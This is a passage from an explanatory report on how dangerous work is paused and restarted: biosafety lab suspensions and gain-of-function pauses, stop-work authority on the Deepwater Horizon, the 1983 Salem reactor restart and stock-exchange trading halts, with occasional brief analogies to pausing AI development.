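| Moderate | A worker handled waste without gloves; the record of a toxin's stock was inaccurate |
| Low | Ceilings had cracks; signs did not show the current rules for protective clothing |

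No set number of findings closes a laboratory, although inspectors treat a repeated fault as more serious. The US Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases reported two breaches of containment, on 1 and 11 July 2019. On 12 July the CDC told it to stop select agent work in the affected areas until it had investigated the root causes and submitted the results. Later that month the CDC suspended the institute's registration until it corrected its deficiencies, a spokeswoman told Army Times (2019).

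According to the U.S. Army (2020), the CDC partly lifted the suspension in November, with Army leaders and the CDC approving each set of studies, and restored the full registration on 27 March 2020. The select agent work had stopped for about four months and run under restrictions for another four. The Army said that employees had never been at risk, which is hard to reconcile with the inspectors' March report, which recorded that the worker without a respirator had been exposed to an airborne select agent.

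The institute reported both July breaches itself, and the order to stop work came a day after the second. A laboratory that expects to be closed for reporting a leak has an incentive to misclassify it, just as a reactor operator may hesitate to trip a reactor if the trip counts against the plant. Inspections reduce this problem. In March, CDC staff spotted some of the unsafe behaviour by watching video of people at work.

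The suspension didn't stop the institute's research on the new coronavirus in early 2020, because that virus was not on the select agent list. The country needed the research, but the exemption did not mean that anyone had found the laboratory safe enough for a new pandemic virus.

### The NIH laboratory on the same site, 2025

NIH runs its own level 4 laboratory at Fort Detrick, the Integrated Research Facility. On 29 April 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), NIH's parent department, halted research there in what it called a safety stand-down. The Office of Representative Elfreth, a Maryland congresswoman, said problems with contract staff had reportedly compromised safety, and mentioned reports of misconduct and a possible exposure to Ebola. *HHS halts work at high-risk infectious disease lab following repeated safety violations* (Schemmel, 2025) cites an unnamed source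 who described repeated incidents going back to the previous administration.

Almost a year later, in a letter dated 18 March 2026, Maryland's members of Congress were still asking what the FBI had found when it investigated, whether any safety procedures had changed after an incident on 10 March 2025, and when the stand-down had officially ended (Office of Senator Van Hollen, 2026). A local radio station, WFMD, described the laboratory as still largely inactive. The government had moved the laboratory to a different division of NIH, and the members of Congress had seen reports that NIH was giving biodefence research a lower priority.

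Officials may have had good reasons to stop work quickly, but without published findings or conditions for reopening, outsiders could not tell whether the laboratory was idle because it was unsafe or because its owners wanted to use it differently. The CDC's records on the Army institute are heavily redacted, but they do list faults and the correction required for each.

### The recombinant DNA pause, 1974–75

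In the early 1970s the biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that can cause tumours into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the bacterium might escape and spread the tumour genes, and he postponed the experiment. In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins, and the other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria.

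The letter had no legal force, but as far as anyone knows, researchers complied. Few laboratories could yet do the experiments, and the researchers in those laboratories mostly knew one another. The signatories included several leaders of the field, who were delaying their own work. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar, California, and agreed on safety conditions under which most of the work could resume.

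In 1974, the scientists acted before any accident and named the experiments they wanted to stop. A researcher could tell fairly easily whether an experiment would join viral DNA to a bacterial plasmid. The later pauses depended on judging whether a modified virus would be more dangerous than its parent, which is much harder.

### The bird flu pause of 2012

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. Ferrets catch flu much as people do, and H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections. An American advisory board recommended withholding details of the experiments from publication, and in January 2012 about forty flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a voluntary pause in this research.

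In 2012, flu researchers promised to stop work for 60 days on making H5N1 more transmissible in mammals, so that governments and scientists could discuss the risks. They continued to test strains found in nature. The pause lasted about a year because the discussion took longer than they had expected and the 60 days were not tied to any particular decision.

Both teams had already done the experiments that caused the alarm, and they published their results during the pause. The pause could still prevent follow-up work, but it came too late to prevent the method's discovery. A developer who waits to pause until a finished AI model shows a dangerous capability would have the same problem.

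### The funding pause of October 2014

Three mishaps in the summer of 2014 led officials to reexamine this research. In June a CDC laboratory failed to kill anthrax bacteria before sending samples to colleagues, who worked without adequate protection. More than 80 workers may have been exposed, according to Lincoln Daily News' *U.S. inspectors find further anthrax violations, mishandling*. In July workers found forgotten vials of smallpox, some still containing live virus, in a storage room on NIH's campus. The CDC then disclosed that one of its laboratories had contaminated a mild flu sample with H5N1 and shipped it to a poultry laboratory. Staff had known for about six weeks before the agency's leaders learned of it.

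In these mishaps, staff had failed to kill bacteria, lost track of old stock and contaminated a sample. None was a gain-of-function experiment, which gives a microbe a new or stronger ability. The CDC's first response fitted the failures better. It stopped its high-containment laboratories from transferring biological material until a committee had reviewed their procedures, as CIDRAP's *More problems shutter CDC labs, prompt review* reported. Experts told CIDRAP that the mishaps also cast new light on gain-of-function work with flu.

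That October the White House cited the mishaps when it paused new federal funding for experiments that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals through the air. It asked researchers who already had funding to stop voluntarily. The mishaps were an indirect but reasonable argument for the pause. They were evidence about how often laboratories make mistakes, though not about how dangerous an altered virus would be. If one of the country's best laboratories could mishandle anthrax, which rarely spreads between people, another could mishandle a flu virus that might start a pandemic.

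Researchers disagreed about how to turn that evidence into a probability. In 2014 the epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated that a laboratory working with a dangerous, transmissible flu virus had between a one in 10,000 and a one in 1,000 chance of starting a pandemic each year. Fouchier calculated that his own laboratory would start one less than once in 33 billion years. Even the lower of Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures is more than three million times as high as Fouchier's. They used accident rates from other laboratories, while he relied on his laboratory's particular precautions. If a rule had stopped research with an annual pandemic risk above one in a million, the work would have been stopped under their estimate but allowed under his.

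### The 2025 order and the 2026 policy

On 5 May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend federally funded research that might be "dangerous gain-of-function" work. In the order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025), he blamed the previous administration for allowing such research with too little oversight. NIH told the scientists it funded to identify any such work they were doing and find safe ways to halt it. Four days after the order, no other agency had issued instructions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025).

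The White House was supposed to publish a permanent policy within 120 days, by early September, but Reason (2025) reported that it missed the deadline. It released the policy on 28 July 2026 (NIH, *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, 2026). Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute, says that about 40 projects had stopped in 2025, roughly half of them related to tuberculosis, and were to stay suspended while agencies worked out the details.

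*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for research that has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes and could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making a microbe more harmful or transmissible, helping it resist drugs or vaccines, letting it infect new hosts, and recreating an extinct one. Research that only might produce such an outcome can still receive funding if an independent body reviews it and the researchers change the experiment to avoid that outcome.

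The policy also requires the leader of a funded project to halt it immediately if at any point it looks as though it may meet the definition of the banned work. The leader must notify the university and the funding agency within 24 hours. A researcher or university can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years for failing to recognise and report such a result.

The policy is dated 20 July, which gave agencies until mid-October to set up the review body and until mid-November to issue guidance to universities. Universities have until mid-January 2027 to set up their own review committees. The 2025 suspension was meant to last about four months while officials wrote a policy. It has continued long after they finished, and it remains in force until the agencies have issued their guidance and the review system exists.

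### Definitions, exemptions and reach

| Pause | Called by | Work stopped | Work that could continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Eleven scientists | Two kinds of recombinant DNA experiment | Most other recombinant DNA work |
| 2012 | About forty flu researchers | Making H5N1 more transmissible in mammals | Tests of natural strains |
| 2014 | White House | New federally funded work expected to enhance three kinds of virus | Tests of natural viruses, exempted projects, private research |
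| 2025 | President Trump | Federally funded work that might dangerously enhance any microbe | Private research |

The 2014 definition depended on what a scientist could reasonably expect, which is hard to judge when the purpose of the research is to find out what will happen. In 2016 NIH had to decide whether the pause covered coronavirus experiments that the American organisation EcoHealth Alliance was funding at the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. Researchers there were putting the spike proteins of newly found bat viruses onto a known bat virus. NIH decided that the pause did not apply, because it did not expect the resulting viruses to be more dangerous.

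NIH attached a numerical stop rule to EcoHealth's grant, which is rare in this field. If a combined virus grew more than ten times as well as its parent, the researchers had to stop and tell NIH. In 2021 NIH said that EcoHealth had failed to promptly report an experiment in which mice infected with a combined virus became sicker than those infected with the original. NIH also said the viruses were too different from the one that causes COVID-19 to have become it. EcoHealth replied that it had given NIH the data in 2018, and that the researchers had measured viral genetic material, not the growth of live virus. The two sides therefore disagreed about which measurement the limit applied to.

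When the White House issued the 2025 order, it complained that researchers had used "subjective interpretation" to escape earlier rules (White House's *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025)). But the 2026 policy still leaves much to interpretation. It bans work with a "substantial risk" of a listed outcome and sends work with a "non-trivial likelihood" of one to reviewers, but gives no figure for either. Two experts could agree that an experiment has a 5% chance of making a virus more transmissible, yet disagree about whether it is banned or only needs review. They would also have to judge whether the harm to society could be significant, which the policy illustrates with examples such as a surge of patients that overwhelms hospitals.

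Cobb (2026) explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that a test based on risk replaces rules built around a list of microbes. This test can cover a virus that nobody has listed yet, such as the new coronavirus in early 2020. But it is harder to apply, because scientists must predict an experiment's result and its effect on the world instead of looking up a name.

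Exemptions can undo much of a pause. Under the 2014 pause, an agency head could exempt work that was urgently necessary for public health or national security, and NIH eventually let about half of the roughly twenty affected projects continue. Several of those projects were trying to give mice a form of MERS so that researchers could test treatments. The exemptions were probably sensible, but their number suggests the original definition covered a good deal of work that officials didn't want to stop. The 2026 policy offers a 30-day review in an emergency or for national security. Under that policy, decisions about what is too dangerous should also take account of medical benefits, so researchers can argue for an exception before anyone applies the ban.

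A funder also has little power over work it doesn't pay for. NIH could set conditions for EcoHealth's grant, but it never obtained the Wuhan laboratory's notebooks. The 2026 policy says Congress would have to act to stop all dangerous gain-of-function research in the United States. Until then, universities with federal life sciences money must report such work even when someone else funds it, while companies with no federal money are only encouraged to follow similar rules. Research done entirely on computers, including the design of new microbes, is mostly exempt, but the policy applies once somebody proposes to make one of those microbes.

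### Did the pauses make research safer?

Supporters of the 1974 pause point out that it gave scientists time to agree on precautions before the technique spread, and that recombinant DNA has caused no known epidemic since. James Watson signed the letter calling for the pause but later regretted it because he thought the danger was imaginary. The safety record is consistent with both views, since either careful rules or a harmless technique would have produced it.

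Critics of the 2026 policy say it is stopping work that was never very dangerous. According to the Huxiu article, they point out that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, and that the suspended projects included antibody studies with no direct link to a pathogen. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins University, thinks the policy is meant to discourage all research on infectious disease. A critic quoted by Infection Control Today (2026) asked what gap another oversight committee would fill.

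The committee would be independent. Agencies had previously reviewed research they wanted to fund, much as Chernobyl's chief engineer approved a bypass for his own plant's test. The new reviewers must confirm that they have no conflicts of interest. They can also audit up to a quarter of the projects whose leaders say the policy does not apply, so a false claim could still go unnoticed. Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight, thinks the policy could prove too loose or too strict.

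Accident counts are unlikely to show whether the 2014 pause prevented accidents. Suppose it had completely stopped work at twenty laboratories for three years, and each would otherwise have had a 1% chance per year of infecting a worker. The pause would have prevented 0.6 infections on average, but there would have been a 55% chance of no infections even without it. Its effect on much rarer events, such as an accident that started a pandemic, would be even harder to detect.

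During and after the 1974 pause, biologists developed weakened bacteria that could barely survive outside a laboratory, which made an escape less dangerous, whatever the original risk had been. The 2012 pause led to a new American procedure for reviewing H5N1 grants, but the researchers already had their high-containment laboratories and later went back to much the same experiments.

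## Stop-work authority in offshore drilling

On an offshore drilling rig, a deckhand can stop a job, whereas governments and senior scientists called most of the laboratory pauses. Stop-work authority is a worker's right or duty to halt a task they judge unsafe. *Stop Work Authority* (2022), a guide from the United Steelworkers union (USW), extends the right to stopping a major process. The union wants the stoppage to last until workers, union and management all agree that the hazard is gone.

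An automatic trip needs a measurable quantity and a threshold set in advance. Many hazards on a rig have neither, such as a badly slung load, a valve in the wrong position, or two gauges that should agree but don't. A worker can notice these even if no one foresaw them. But stop-work authority depends on the worker recognising the danger and being willing to speak up, and on the others obeying. The crew of the Deepwater Horizon had the authority to stop work, but they misread the signs of danger.

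### The negative pressure test

On 20 April 2010, the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon, which BP had hired from its owner, Transocean, was finishing the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico, about six weeks behind schedule. The crew had cemented the bottom of the well to keep out oil and gas, which heavy drilling mud was also holding back. Before replacing much of the mud with seawater, the crew had to test whether the cement would hold without it.

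The crew used a negative pressure test to check whether the well was sealed. They pumped seawater down to 8,367 feet and closed a rubber seal around the drill pipe, so that the mud above no longer pressed on the well. Replacing mud of about 14 pounds per gallon with seawater of 8.6 reduced the pressure on the well by roughly 2,300 pounds per square inch (psi). They then opened the drill pipe until its pressure fell to zero, closed it and watched the pressure, which stays at zero in a sealed well and rises if something is leaking in.

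The times and readings below come from the chief counsel's report for the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling.

| Time | What the crew did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| About 5:00 p.m. | Tried to bring the drill pipe to zero | Pressure stuck at 260 psi, then rose to 1,262 |
| 5:26 p.m. | Tightened a leaking seal and tried again | Reached zero, then rose to 773 psi |
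| About 5:53 p.m. | Released the pressure through the kill line, a second pipe into the well | Drill pipe fell to zero, then rose to 1,400 psi over 30 to 40 minutes |
| 7:15 to 7:45 p.m. | Watched the kill line instead | Kill line stayed at zero; drill pipe stayed at 1,400 psi |

The investigators compare the two pipes to two straws in one glass of water. Both should have shown the same pressure, so one reading was wrong. Something had probably blocked the kill line, possibly a thick fluid that BP had made from leftover materials. BP pumped 454 barrels of this fluid through the well so it could legally dump the fluid overboard instead of shipping it ashore as hazardous waste.

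In a reactor protection system, this would be two channels that disagree. Under one-out-of-two voting, the 1,400 psi reading alone would have stopped the job, but the crew accepted the other reading, which allowed them to continue.

### How the crew explained the reading away

BP's two supervisors on the rig, Bob Kaluza and Don Vidrine, worried about the 1,400 psi. According to BP witnesses, Jason Anderson, an experienced Transocean drilling supervisor, told the two men that heavy mud above the rubber seal was pushing on it and passing pressure into the well. He called this a "bladder effect" and said it happened all the time. A BP trainee asked about it and accepted the answer. Vidrine kept bringing it up for so long that the crew found it funny.

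Every industry expert the investigators consulted agreed that no such effect exists. The account of the conversation is one-sided, though. Anderson and other members of the drilling crew died that night, Kaluza and Vidrine declined to speak to the investigators, and Transocean disputes BP's version.

Vidrine eventually judged the test a success, and nobody disagreed. The National Commission's investigators noted that the rig crew had the authority to stop work over a safety concern. They also thought the long search for consensus had probably obscured who was responsible for the decision.

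The surviving accounts describe people who had convinced themselves there was no danger, though fear may also have played some part. They had little to check their reasoning against, because neither company had a standard procedure for the test, federal regulators did not require one, and nobody on the rig had calculated what pressures or volumes to expect. On the second attempt, 15 barrels of fluid came out, when a simple calculation would have predicted three to five. The investigators recommended that future procedures include written criteria for passing and failing. With such criteria, a junior worker could have pointed to a number instead of having to win an argument about physics with a more experienced colleague.

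A call to someone outside the room might also have helped. Vidrine spoke by phone to a BP engineer in Houston about an hour after the test, but told him that the crew had resolved the problem. Less than a week after the blowout, one of the two supervisors was still defending the bladder effect to senior engineers. BP's vice president for drilling replied with a string of question marks. Bartlit Beck's *Presidential Oil Spill Commission Releases Report from Chief Counsel, Fred Bartlit*, a summary from the chief counsel's law firm, also describes confusion at BP after a reorganisation and quotes the question "What is my authority?" from an email.

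The crew kept replacing mud with seawater, and oil and gas flowed up the well. At about 9:49 p.m. the gas exploded, killing eleven people.

### An alarm that waited for a person

The rig's general alarm did not sound automatically when a detector found gas. Mike Williams, Transocean's chief electronics technician, testified that he had found the system "inhibited" about a year earlier. A detector could still alert the control panel, but someone had to decide whether to sound the general alarm. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Safety systems were bypassed, rig worker says* (2010), Williams was told that managers did not want false alarms waking people at 3 a.m., and he last complained three days before the explosion.

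Transocean replied in Fox News' *Rig worker fire alarm system on gulf rig disabled before oil spill* that the detectors worked, the bridge monitored them, and too many false alarms are themselves a safety risk. *USCG Deepwater Horizon Investigation Report REVIEW*, from the shipping site gCaptain, partly supports this, explaining that crews inhibit detectors in places such as welding shops, or cabins where shower steam can look like smoke.

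Inhibiting the alarm replaced an automatic trip with a human decision that had to be made in very little time. The bridge crew sounded the general alarm only after the explosion. WBUR's *Worker* (2010) reported that Williams thought a fully working system would probably have sounded before it. An earlier alarm could not have stopped the blowout, but it might have got people away from the most dangerous areas. An alarm that sounded automatically only when two detectors triggered could have let the crew keep most of their sleep.

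### Who may stop the work, and who may restart it

Stop-work authority was voluntary in American waters until the federal government made it compulsory in a rule published in the Federal Register (2013). Some commenters wanted to keep it voluntary, noting that workers in past accidents had hesitated to use it for fear of reprisal. The Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), which then regulated offshore safety, thought this hesitation was a reason to require it. Operators had to comply by June 2014.

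eCFR's *Safety and Environmental Management Systems (SEMS)* (2026) gives the current text. Under section 250.1930, an operator must give everyone on the facility, contractors included, the responsibility and authority to stop work or decline a task when there is an imminent risk or danger. This means anything that could reasonably be expected to cause death, serious physical harm or significant environmental harm. People who receive an order to stop must obey immediately, and the person in charge of the job must see that it stops safely. Operators must train newcomers in the procedure, review it at safety meetings and include it in the written hazard analysis for each job.

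Section 250.1931 requires the operator to identify one person with ultimate work authority, the final say over activities on the facility. Everyone must know who holds it, including when it changes hands. If several facilities work together, one person must hold it over all of them. On the Deepwater Horizon, command was divided between the installation manager and the ship's captain, and during the emergency people were unsure who could order the rig to disconnect from the well.

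Anyone can stop the work, but only the holder of ultimate work authority can decide whether it may resume, and that decision must be recorded in writing. One commenter thought the immediate supervisor would be a better judge, but BSEE answered that the person responsible for the whole facility was best qualified. That person may also be under the most pressure to keep to the schedule. The steelworkers' union would also give workers a say in the restart.

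Industry commenters also asked BSEE to limit the authority to dangers that were "significant" as well as imminent, since most offshore work carries some danger. The agency refused because significance would be hard to quantify. The Macondo crew might have carried on even under this rule. A leaking well is clearly an imminent danger, but the crew had persuaded themselves that the well was not leaking.

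By mid-August 2026 neither section had changed since 2013. The Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement's *Oil and Gas and Sulfur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2026), a rule issued that June, updated industry standards that operators must follow but did not change either authority. The Department of the Interior's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, an order of 10 July 2026, merged BSEE with the bureau that leases the seabed to oil companies and kept all existing regulations in force.

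The department had separated these functions after the disaster, partly to prevent conflicts of interest. It now argues that the companies' operational failures, rather than its own structure, caused the accident. It still keeps revenue collection separate. Stevenson (2026) reports in *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* that former investigators fear the merger will weaken safety oversight. The merger does not affect a worker's right to stop a job, but a worker whose employer ignores that right may now have to complain to an agency that also promotes drilling.

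### Why workers hold back

The federal rule requires operators to keep records of stop-work training, but not to report how often anyone stops work. Most of the evidence therefore comes from surveys and interviews.

In March 2010, about five weeks before the explosion, researchers working for Transocean surveyed the crew of the Deepwater Horizon. They found the rig fairly strong on safety overall, but 46% of those surveyed thought some of the workforce feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations.

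More recent surveys suggest that the problem extends beyond one rig. Australian Unions' *Health and safety in the offshore oil and gas industry* (2026) reports that one in four offshore workers felt pressure from management not to report safety issues. Unions have an interest in the result, and workers with grievances may have been more likely to respond. HSE Review's *A newly published report on workboat and offshore support vessel (OSV) safety* describes a study in which half of support-vessel crews would compromise safety rather than say no to clients or senior managers. Only 50 people took part, so even a random sample would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

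The best evidence on how rank affects speaking up comes from aviation. For *Silence That May Kill*, Bienefeld and Grote (2012) surveyed 1,751 crew members at a European airline about times they had kept quiet about a safety concern. Captains kept quiet least often. Those who kept quiet mainly feared damaging relationships or being punished, or felt pressure to keep the flight on schedule. In SHRM's *Stopping unsafe work*, a safety practitioner says workers on other sites hesitate for similar reasons, such as being new to a crew or hearing colleagues say they have always done the job this way.

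A worker who is unsure whether a stop is needed has less reason to call one than the company does. The Deepwater Horizon cost BP about $1 million a day. If flushing out the thick fluid and repeating the test had taken four hours, it would have cost about $170,000. The disaster cost BP more than $60 billion, so the repeat would have been worth paying for even if it had only a one in 360,000 chance of preventing the blowout. But a worker who calls for an unnecessary repeat delays a job that is already late and annoys a supervisor, and a worker whose call prevents a disaster gets no share of the $60 billion the company saves. An engineer at an AI company who wants to halt a training run would face a similar choice.

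For *Why Formal Stop Work Schemes Do Not Work*, Greenshields (2017) interviewed six people from safety-critical industries in western Canada and found that the schemes work differently in practice than companies describe. Six interviews are too few to show how common this is, but they are a reason not to treat a written policy as proof that workers will use it.

There is plenty of advice on getting workers to use stop-work authority, but it rests mostly on experience rather than trials. Experts in Safety+Health's *Stop-work authority* recommend training everyone, investigating each stoppage and thanking the person who called it. The thanks probably matter most after a false alarm, when colleagues see how someone who stopped work by mistake is treated. Toyota makes it easier to raise a problem by not stopping the assembly line at once. A worker who pulls the cord summons a team leader, and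 the line halts only if they cannot fix the problem before the car reaches the end of that work station. BSEE considered a suggestion that operators survey their workers anonymously every three years, which would have shown whether people felt able to stop a job. It saw value in the idea but left it for a possible future rule.

### The 2010 drilling moratorium

At the end of May 2010, with oil still pouring from the Macondo well, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered a six-month halt to drilling in more than 500 feet of water. The order stopped work at 33 deepwater rigs in the Gulf. No existing rule required other rigs to stop after a blowout on one, so the department had to justify the scope of the halt after ordering it.

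Hornbeck Offshore Services, whose ships supply the rigs, and other companies sued. On 22 June Judge Martin Feldman, of the federal court in New Orleans, blocked the moratorium because he thought the companies would probably show that it was arbitrary. The department had not explained why a failure on one rig meant that all the others were dangerous. He also could not find the moratorium's 500-foot threshold in the department's safety report, which seemed to treat deep water as starting at 1,000 feet. The report had also implied that outside engineers supported the moratorium, but the draft they reviewed had proposed a narrower one.

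An appeals court refused to suspend his ruling. On 12 July Salazar withdrew the first order and issued another, due to run until 30 November, though he lifted it in October. The new order replaced the depth limit with a test based on equipment, but it stopped mostly the same rigs. It covered wells drilled with a blowout preventer (the stack of valves meant to seal a well in an emergency) on the seabed or on a floating facility.

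But Salazar's new reasons were better. He argued that the accident had raised doubts about blowout preventers in general, and that the Macondo spill was tying up the ships and equipment needed to respond to a second blowout. That shortage was a reason to stop even well-run rigs, so the department could make the case without inspecting each one. A government that wanted to stop every AI developer after an accident at one of them would need a similar argument, for instance that they all relied on the monitoring method that had failed.

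Hornbeck accused the department of defying the court by imposing a second, nearly identical halt. Feldman agreed and held the department in contempt in February 2011. The appeals court reversed the contempt ruling in November 2012 because his injunction had blocked the first order but had not forbidden a second.

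## Restarting after a reactor trip, a trading halt or a moratorium

A stop can end when a set time has passed, when somebody has found and corrected the cause, or when new rules are in place. Exchanges mainly wait for a set time, reactor operators look for a cause, and governments that impose a moratorium usually wait for rules. Interior Secretary Ken Salazar, for example, lifted the 2010 drilling moratorium seven weeks early, after issuing new safety rules. A set time can pass while the danger remains, and rules can take years to write. Looking for a cause seems safer, but it can fail if people stop looking too soon, as the staff did at the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey.

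### The failed trip that nobody noticed

On 22 February 1983, Salem's Unit 1 was starting up at about 20% power when an electrical fault knocked out a reactor coolant pump, the controls of the main feedwater pump and the normal lighting. The water level in a steam generator fell, and the protection system signalled a trip, but neither of the two trip breakers opened. The supervisor had ordered a manual trip at almost the same moment. The operator accidentally pulled the handle off the switch and had to put it back, but shut the reactor down 3.6 seconds after the automatic signal. With so many alarms sounding, nobody noticed that the automatic trip had failed.

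The plant's computer had recorded the failure. Its printout gave the times of the automatic signal, the manual signal and the opening of the breakers. A working breaker would have opened within a fraction of a second of the automatic signal, before the operator acted. The staff who reviewed the printout checked the order of events but not the intervals between them, according to the NRC's June 1983 letter to Senator Joseph Biden. They were concentrating on the electrical fault and the lost pumps. The assistant general manager was satisfied that the staff had understood and corrected those problems, and he approved the restart on the afternoon of 23 February.

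The reactor then ran without a dependable automatic trip until 25 February, when the steam generator level fell again, this time at 12% power. Both breakers again failed to open. The operators took 20 to 30 seconds to trip the reactor by hand, partly because they did not trust the alarm. They took about half an hour to realise that the automatic system had failed. The next day, questions from the NRC prompted the company to reread the first printout, and it found the earlier failure.

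Neither event seriously threatened the public, because power was low and the operators acted quickly. At full power, with all feedwater lost, they would have had about a minute and a half to trip the reactor before the pressure could start to deform valves needed for emergency cooling.

Biden asked how something so improbable could happen twice in three days. A government study had put the chance that a reactor of this kind would fail to trip at about one in 28,000 per attempt. At that rate, the chance of two independent failures in a row would be less than one in 700 million. But nobody had repaired the breakers after the first failure, so the two failures were not independent and the second was likely.

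### What was wrong with the breakers

The breakers carried the current that held up the control rods, and opening either one would have dropped the rods. Each breaker had two devices that could open it. One, the undervoltage attachment, had a coil that held a latch in place while the coil had power. When a trip signal cut the power, the latch released and a lever lifted the bar that opened the breaker. The other device, the shunt trip, opened the breaker when it received power. The automatic signal went only to the undervoltage attachment, but the manual switch operated both devices, so an operator could still trip the reactor when the undervoltage attachments stuck.

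The undervoltage attachment protects against a power failure, because losing power also trips the reactor, but this doesn't help if friction makes the attachment stick. *Salem Restart Status Report* (Dircks, 1983), by the NRC's executive director for operations, lists dirt, wear, corrosion and lack of lubrication as possible causes of the sticking, and found no main one. Testing finds hidden faults, but it can also help cause them, since frequent use was probably the largest source of wear. The company had been operating the breakers every week as a test, and the NRC staff had it test each shunt trip monthly instead.

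Salem had earlier warnings, when a breaker at its other reactor failed a test in August 1982 and when one failed during a real trip in January 1983. Technicians then cleaned and lubricated the attachments at Unit 1, but they did not follow the manufacturer's 1974 instructions, which the company said it had not known about. The work order wrongly classed the job as unrelated to safety, so nobody from quality assurance checked it. Both of Unit 1's breakers had the same poor maintenance, so having two gave little protection.

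### What the NRC required before a restart

This time the NRC decided when Salem could restart. Its staff separated the work the company had to finish first from the work that could wait. The company had to fit new undervoltage attachments to all four of Unit 1's breakers (the two main ones and two used during testing). The manufacturer tested each attachment 25 times, and the company tested it ten more times after installation. The company's testing programme would have tolerated some failures if enough successes followed, but the NRC's consultant insisted that a single failure should disqualify an attachment. A 2,000-cycle test of how the breakers wear could wait until after the restart.

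The staff also checked whether operators had learned the new instructions for a failed trip. In a sample of five test papers, only one trainee had listed all seven steps correctly, so the NRC wanted trainees to practise them in the control room before the restart.

After the NRC made the company find a cause, its commissioners allowed the restart that spring and proposed an $850,000 fine. One of them, Victor Gilinsky, was not convinced that the company had found and corrected the underlying causes. He pointed out that the commissioners had based the restart decision on documents that omitted some of the most important violations, which appeared only later, in the papers supporting the fine.

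In July 1983 the NRC extended the lessons to every American reactor through Generic Letter 83-28, *Required Actions Based on Generic Implications of Salem ATWS Events*. Owners had 120 days to state under oath how they complied. The letter covered post-trip reviews, equipment records, maintenance and testing. According to the NRC's *Issue 75*, plants with Westinghouse or Babcock & Wilcox reactors also had to connect the automatic signal to the shunt trip, so that one sticking device could no longer block an automatic trip.

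The agency later drew up guidelines for the post-trip review from the best features of the companies' replies. NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report for Generic Letter 83-28, Item 1.1* sets out what a review team should establish before a restart:

- the root cause of the trip and the sequence of events;
- whether staff have taken the immediate steps needed to correct that cause;
- whether the major safety systems responded within their specified limits;
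- whether the review has uncovered a new safety concern, such as a fault that occurs much more often than expected.

If the team cannot satisfy all of these conditions, a separate committee at the plant must assess the event. At Salem, the question about safety systems should have exposed the failure on 22 February, if somebody had compared the times on the printout. The question about frequency might have exposed it too, since breakers had already failed twice in six months at the other reactor.

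The guidelines call for a team leader of at least shift supervisor rank who holds or has held a senior operator's licence. A second member should be an engineer trained to analyse how the plant behaves during a disturbance. Both must agree to recommend a restart, and if either objects, the decision goes to the committee.

At Salem, the operations manager made the final decision on restarting if the cause of the trip was clear and everything had worked. Otherwise, the general manager decided after a review committee had examined the event. The NRC staff doubted that operators could yet interpret the computer printouts reliably, so the company agreed to have an instrument specialist read every printout before a restart.

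All of these people work for the plant's owner. Federal rules take the decision away from the owner only in more serious cases. According to the eCFR, a reactor that exceeds a safety limit must stay shut until the NRC authorises a restart. The NRC has also kept plants shut because of poor management, but for years it had no clear standard for letting them reopen. *Nuclear Regulation* (1989), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, on the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, found the NRC's restart actions reasonable but concluded that the agency needed criteria for restarts. GAO reported that in the 1990s Salem was again among the plants that needed the NRC's approval to restart.

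### Why a trading halt runs on a clock

A trading halt gives traders time to read the news, find cash and place orders. The exchange cannot wait for someone to correct the cause of the fall, because a 7% drop in share prices may be a sensible response to bad news. It also cannot wait for the market to calm down, because it would have no prices to judge by. A fixed end to the halt lets investors know how long they will be locked in, which should weaken the magnet effect. American exchanges now use 15 minutes, although no calculation shows that this is the right length.

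The clock determines only when an exchange may try to reopen. To find a price, the exchange holds an auction, collecting buy and sell orders during the halt and looking for the single price at which the most shares can trade. In an invented example, a fund worth about $27 a share has plunged to $20 in a panic, and these orders arrive.

| Price | Shares buyers want at this price | Shares sellers offer at this price | Shares that can trade |
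|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 90,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| $22 | 80,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| $25 | 60,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| $27 | 50,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| $29 | 30,000 | 70,000 | 30,000 |

The auction price should be $27, because everyone willing to trade at that price can find a partner. But exchanges limit how far an auction price may move, so that a few strange orders cannot set an absurd price. If the limit here is $22, only 20,000 shares trade, and buyers still want another 60,000. When ordinary trading resumes, those buyers push the price up quickly, which can set off another halt.

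### The repeated halts of 24 August 2015

On the morning of 24 August 2015, some exchange-traded products, mostly funds that trade like shares, were halted more than once under Limit Up-Limit Down, a rule that pauses trading in single shares and funds for at least five minutes. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* gives the SEC's count of 1,278 halts. Of these, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products, so at least 731 were repeat halts. *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, an SEC staff study by Gerig and Murphy (2016), found that about one exchange-traded fund in five was paused.

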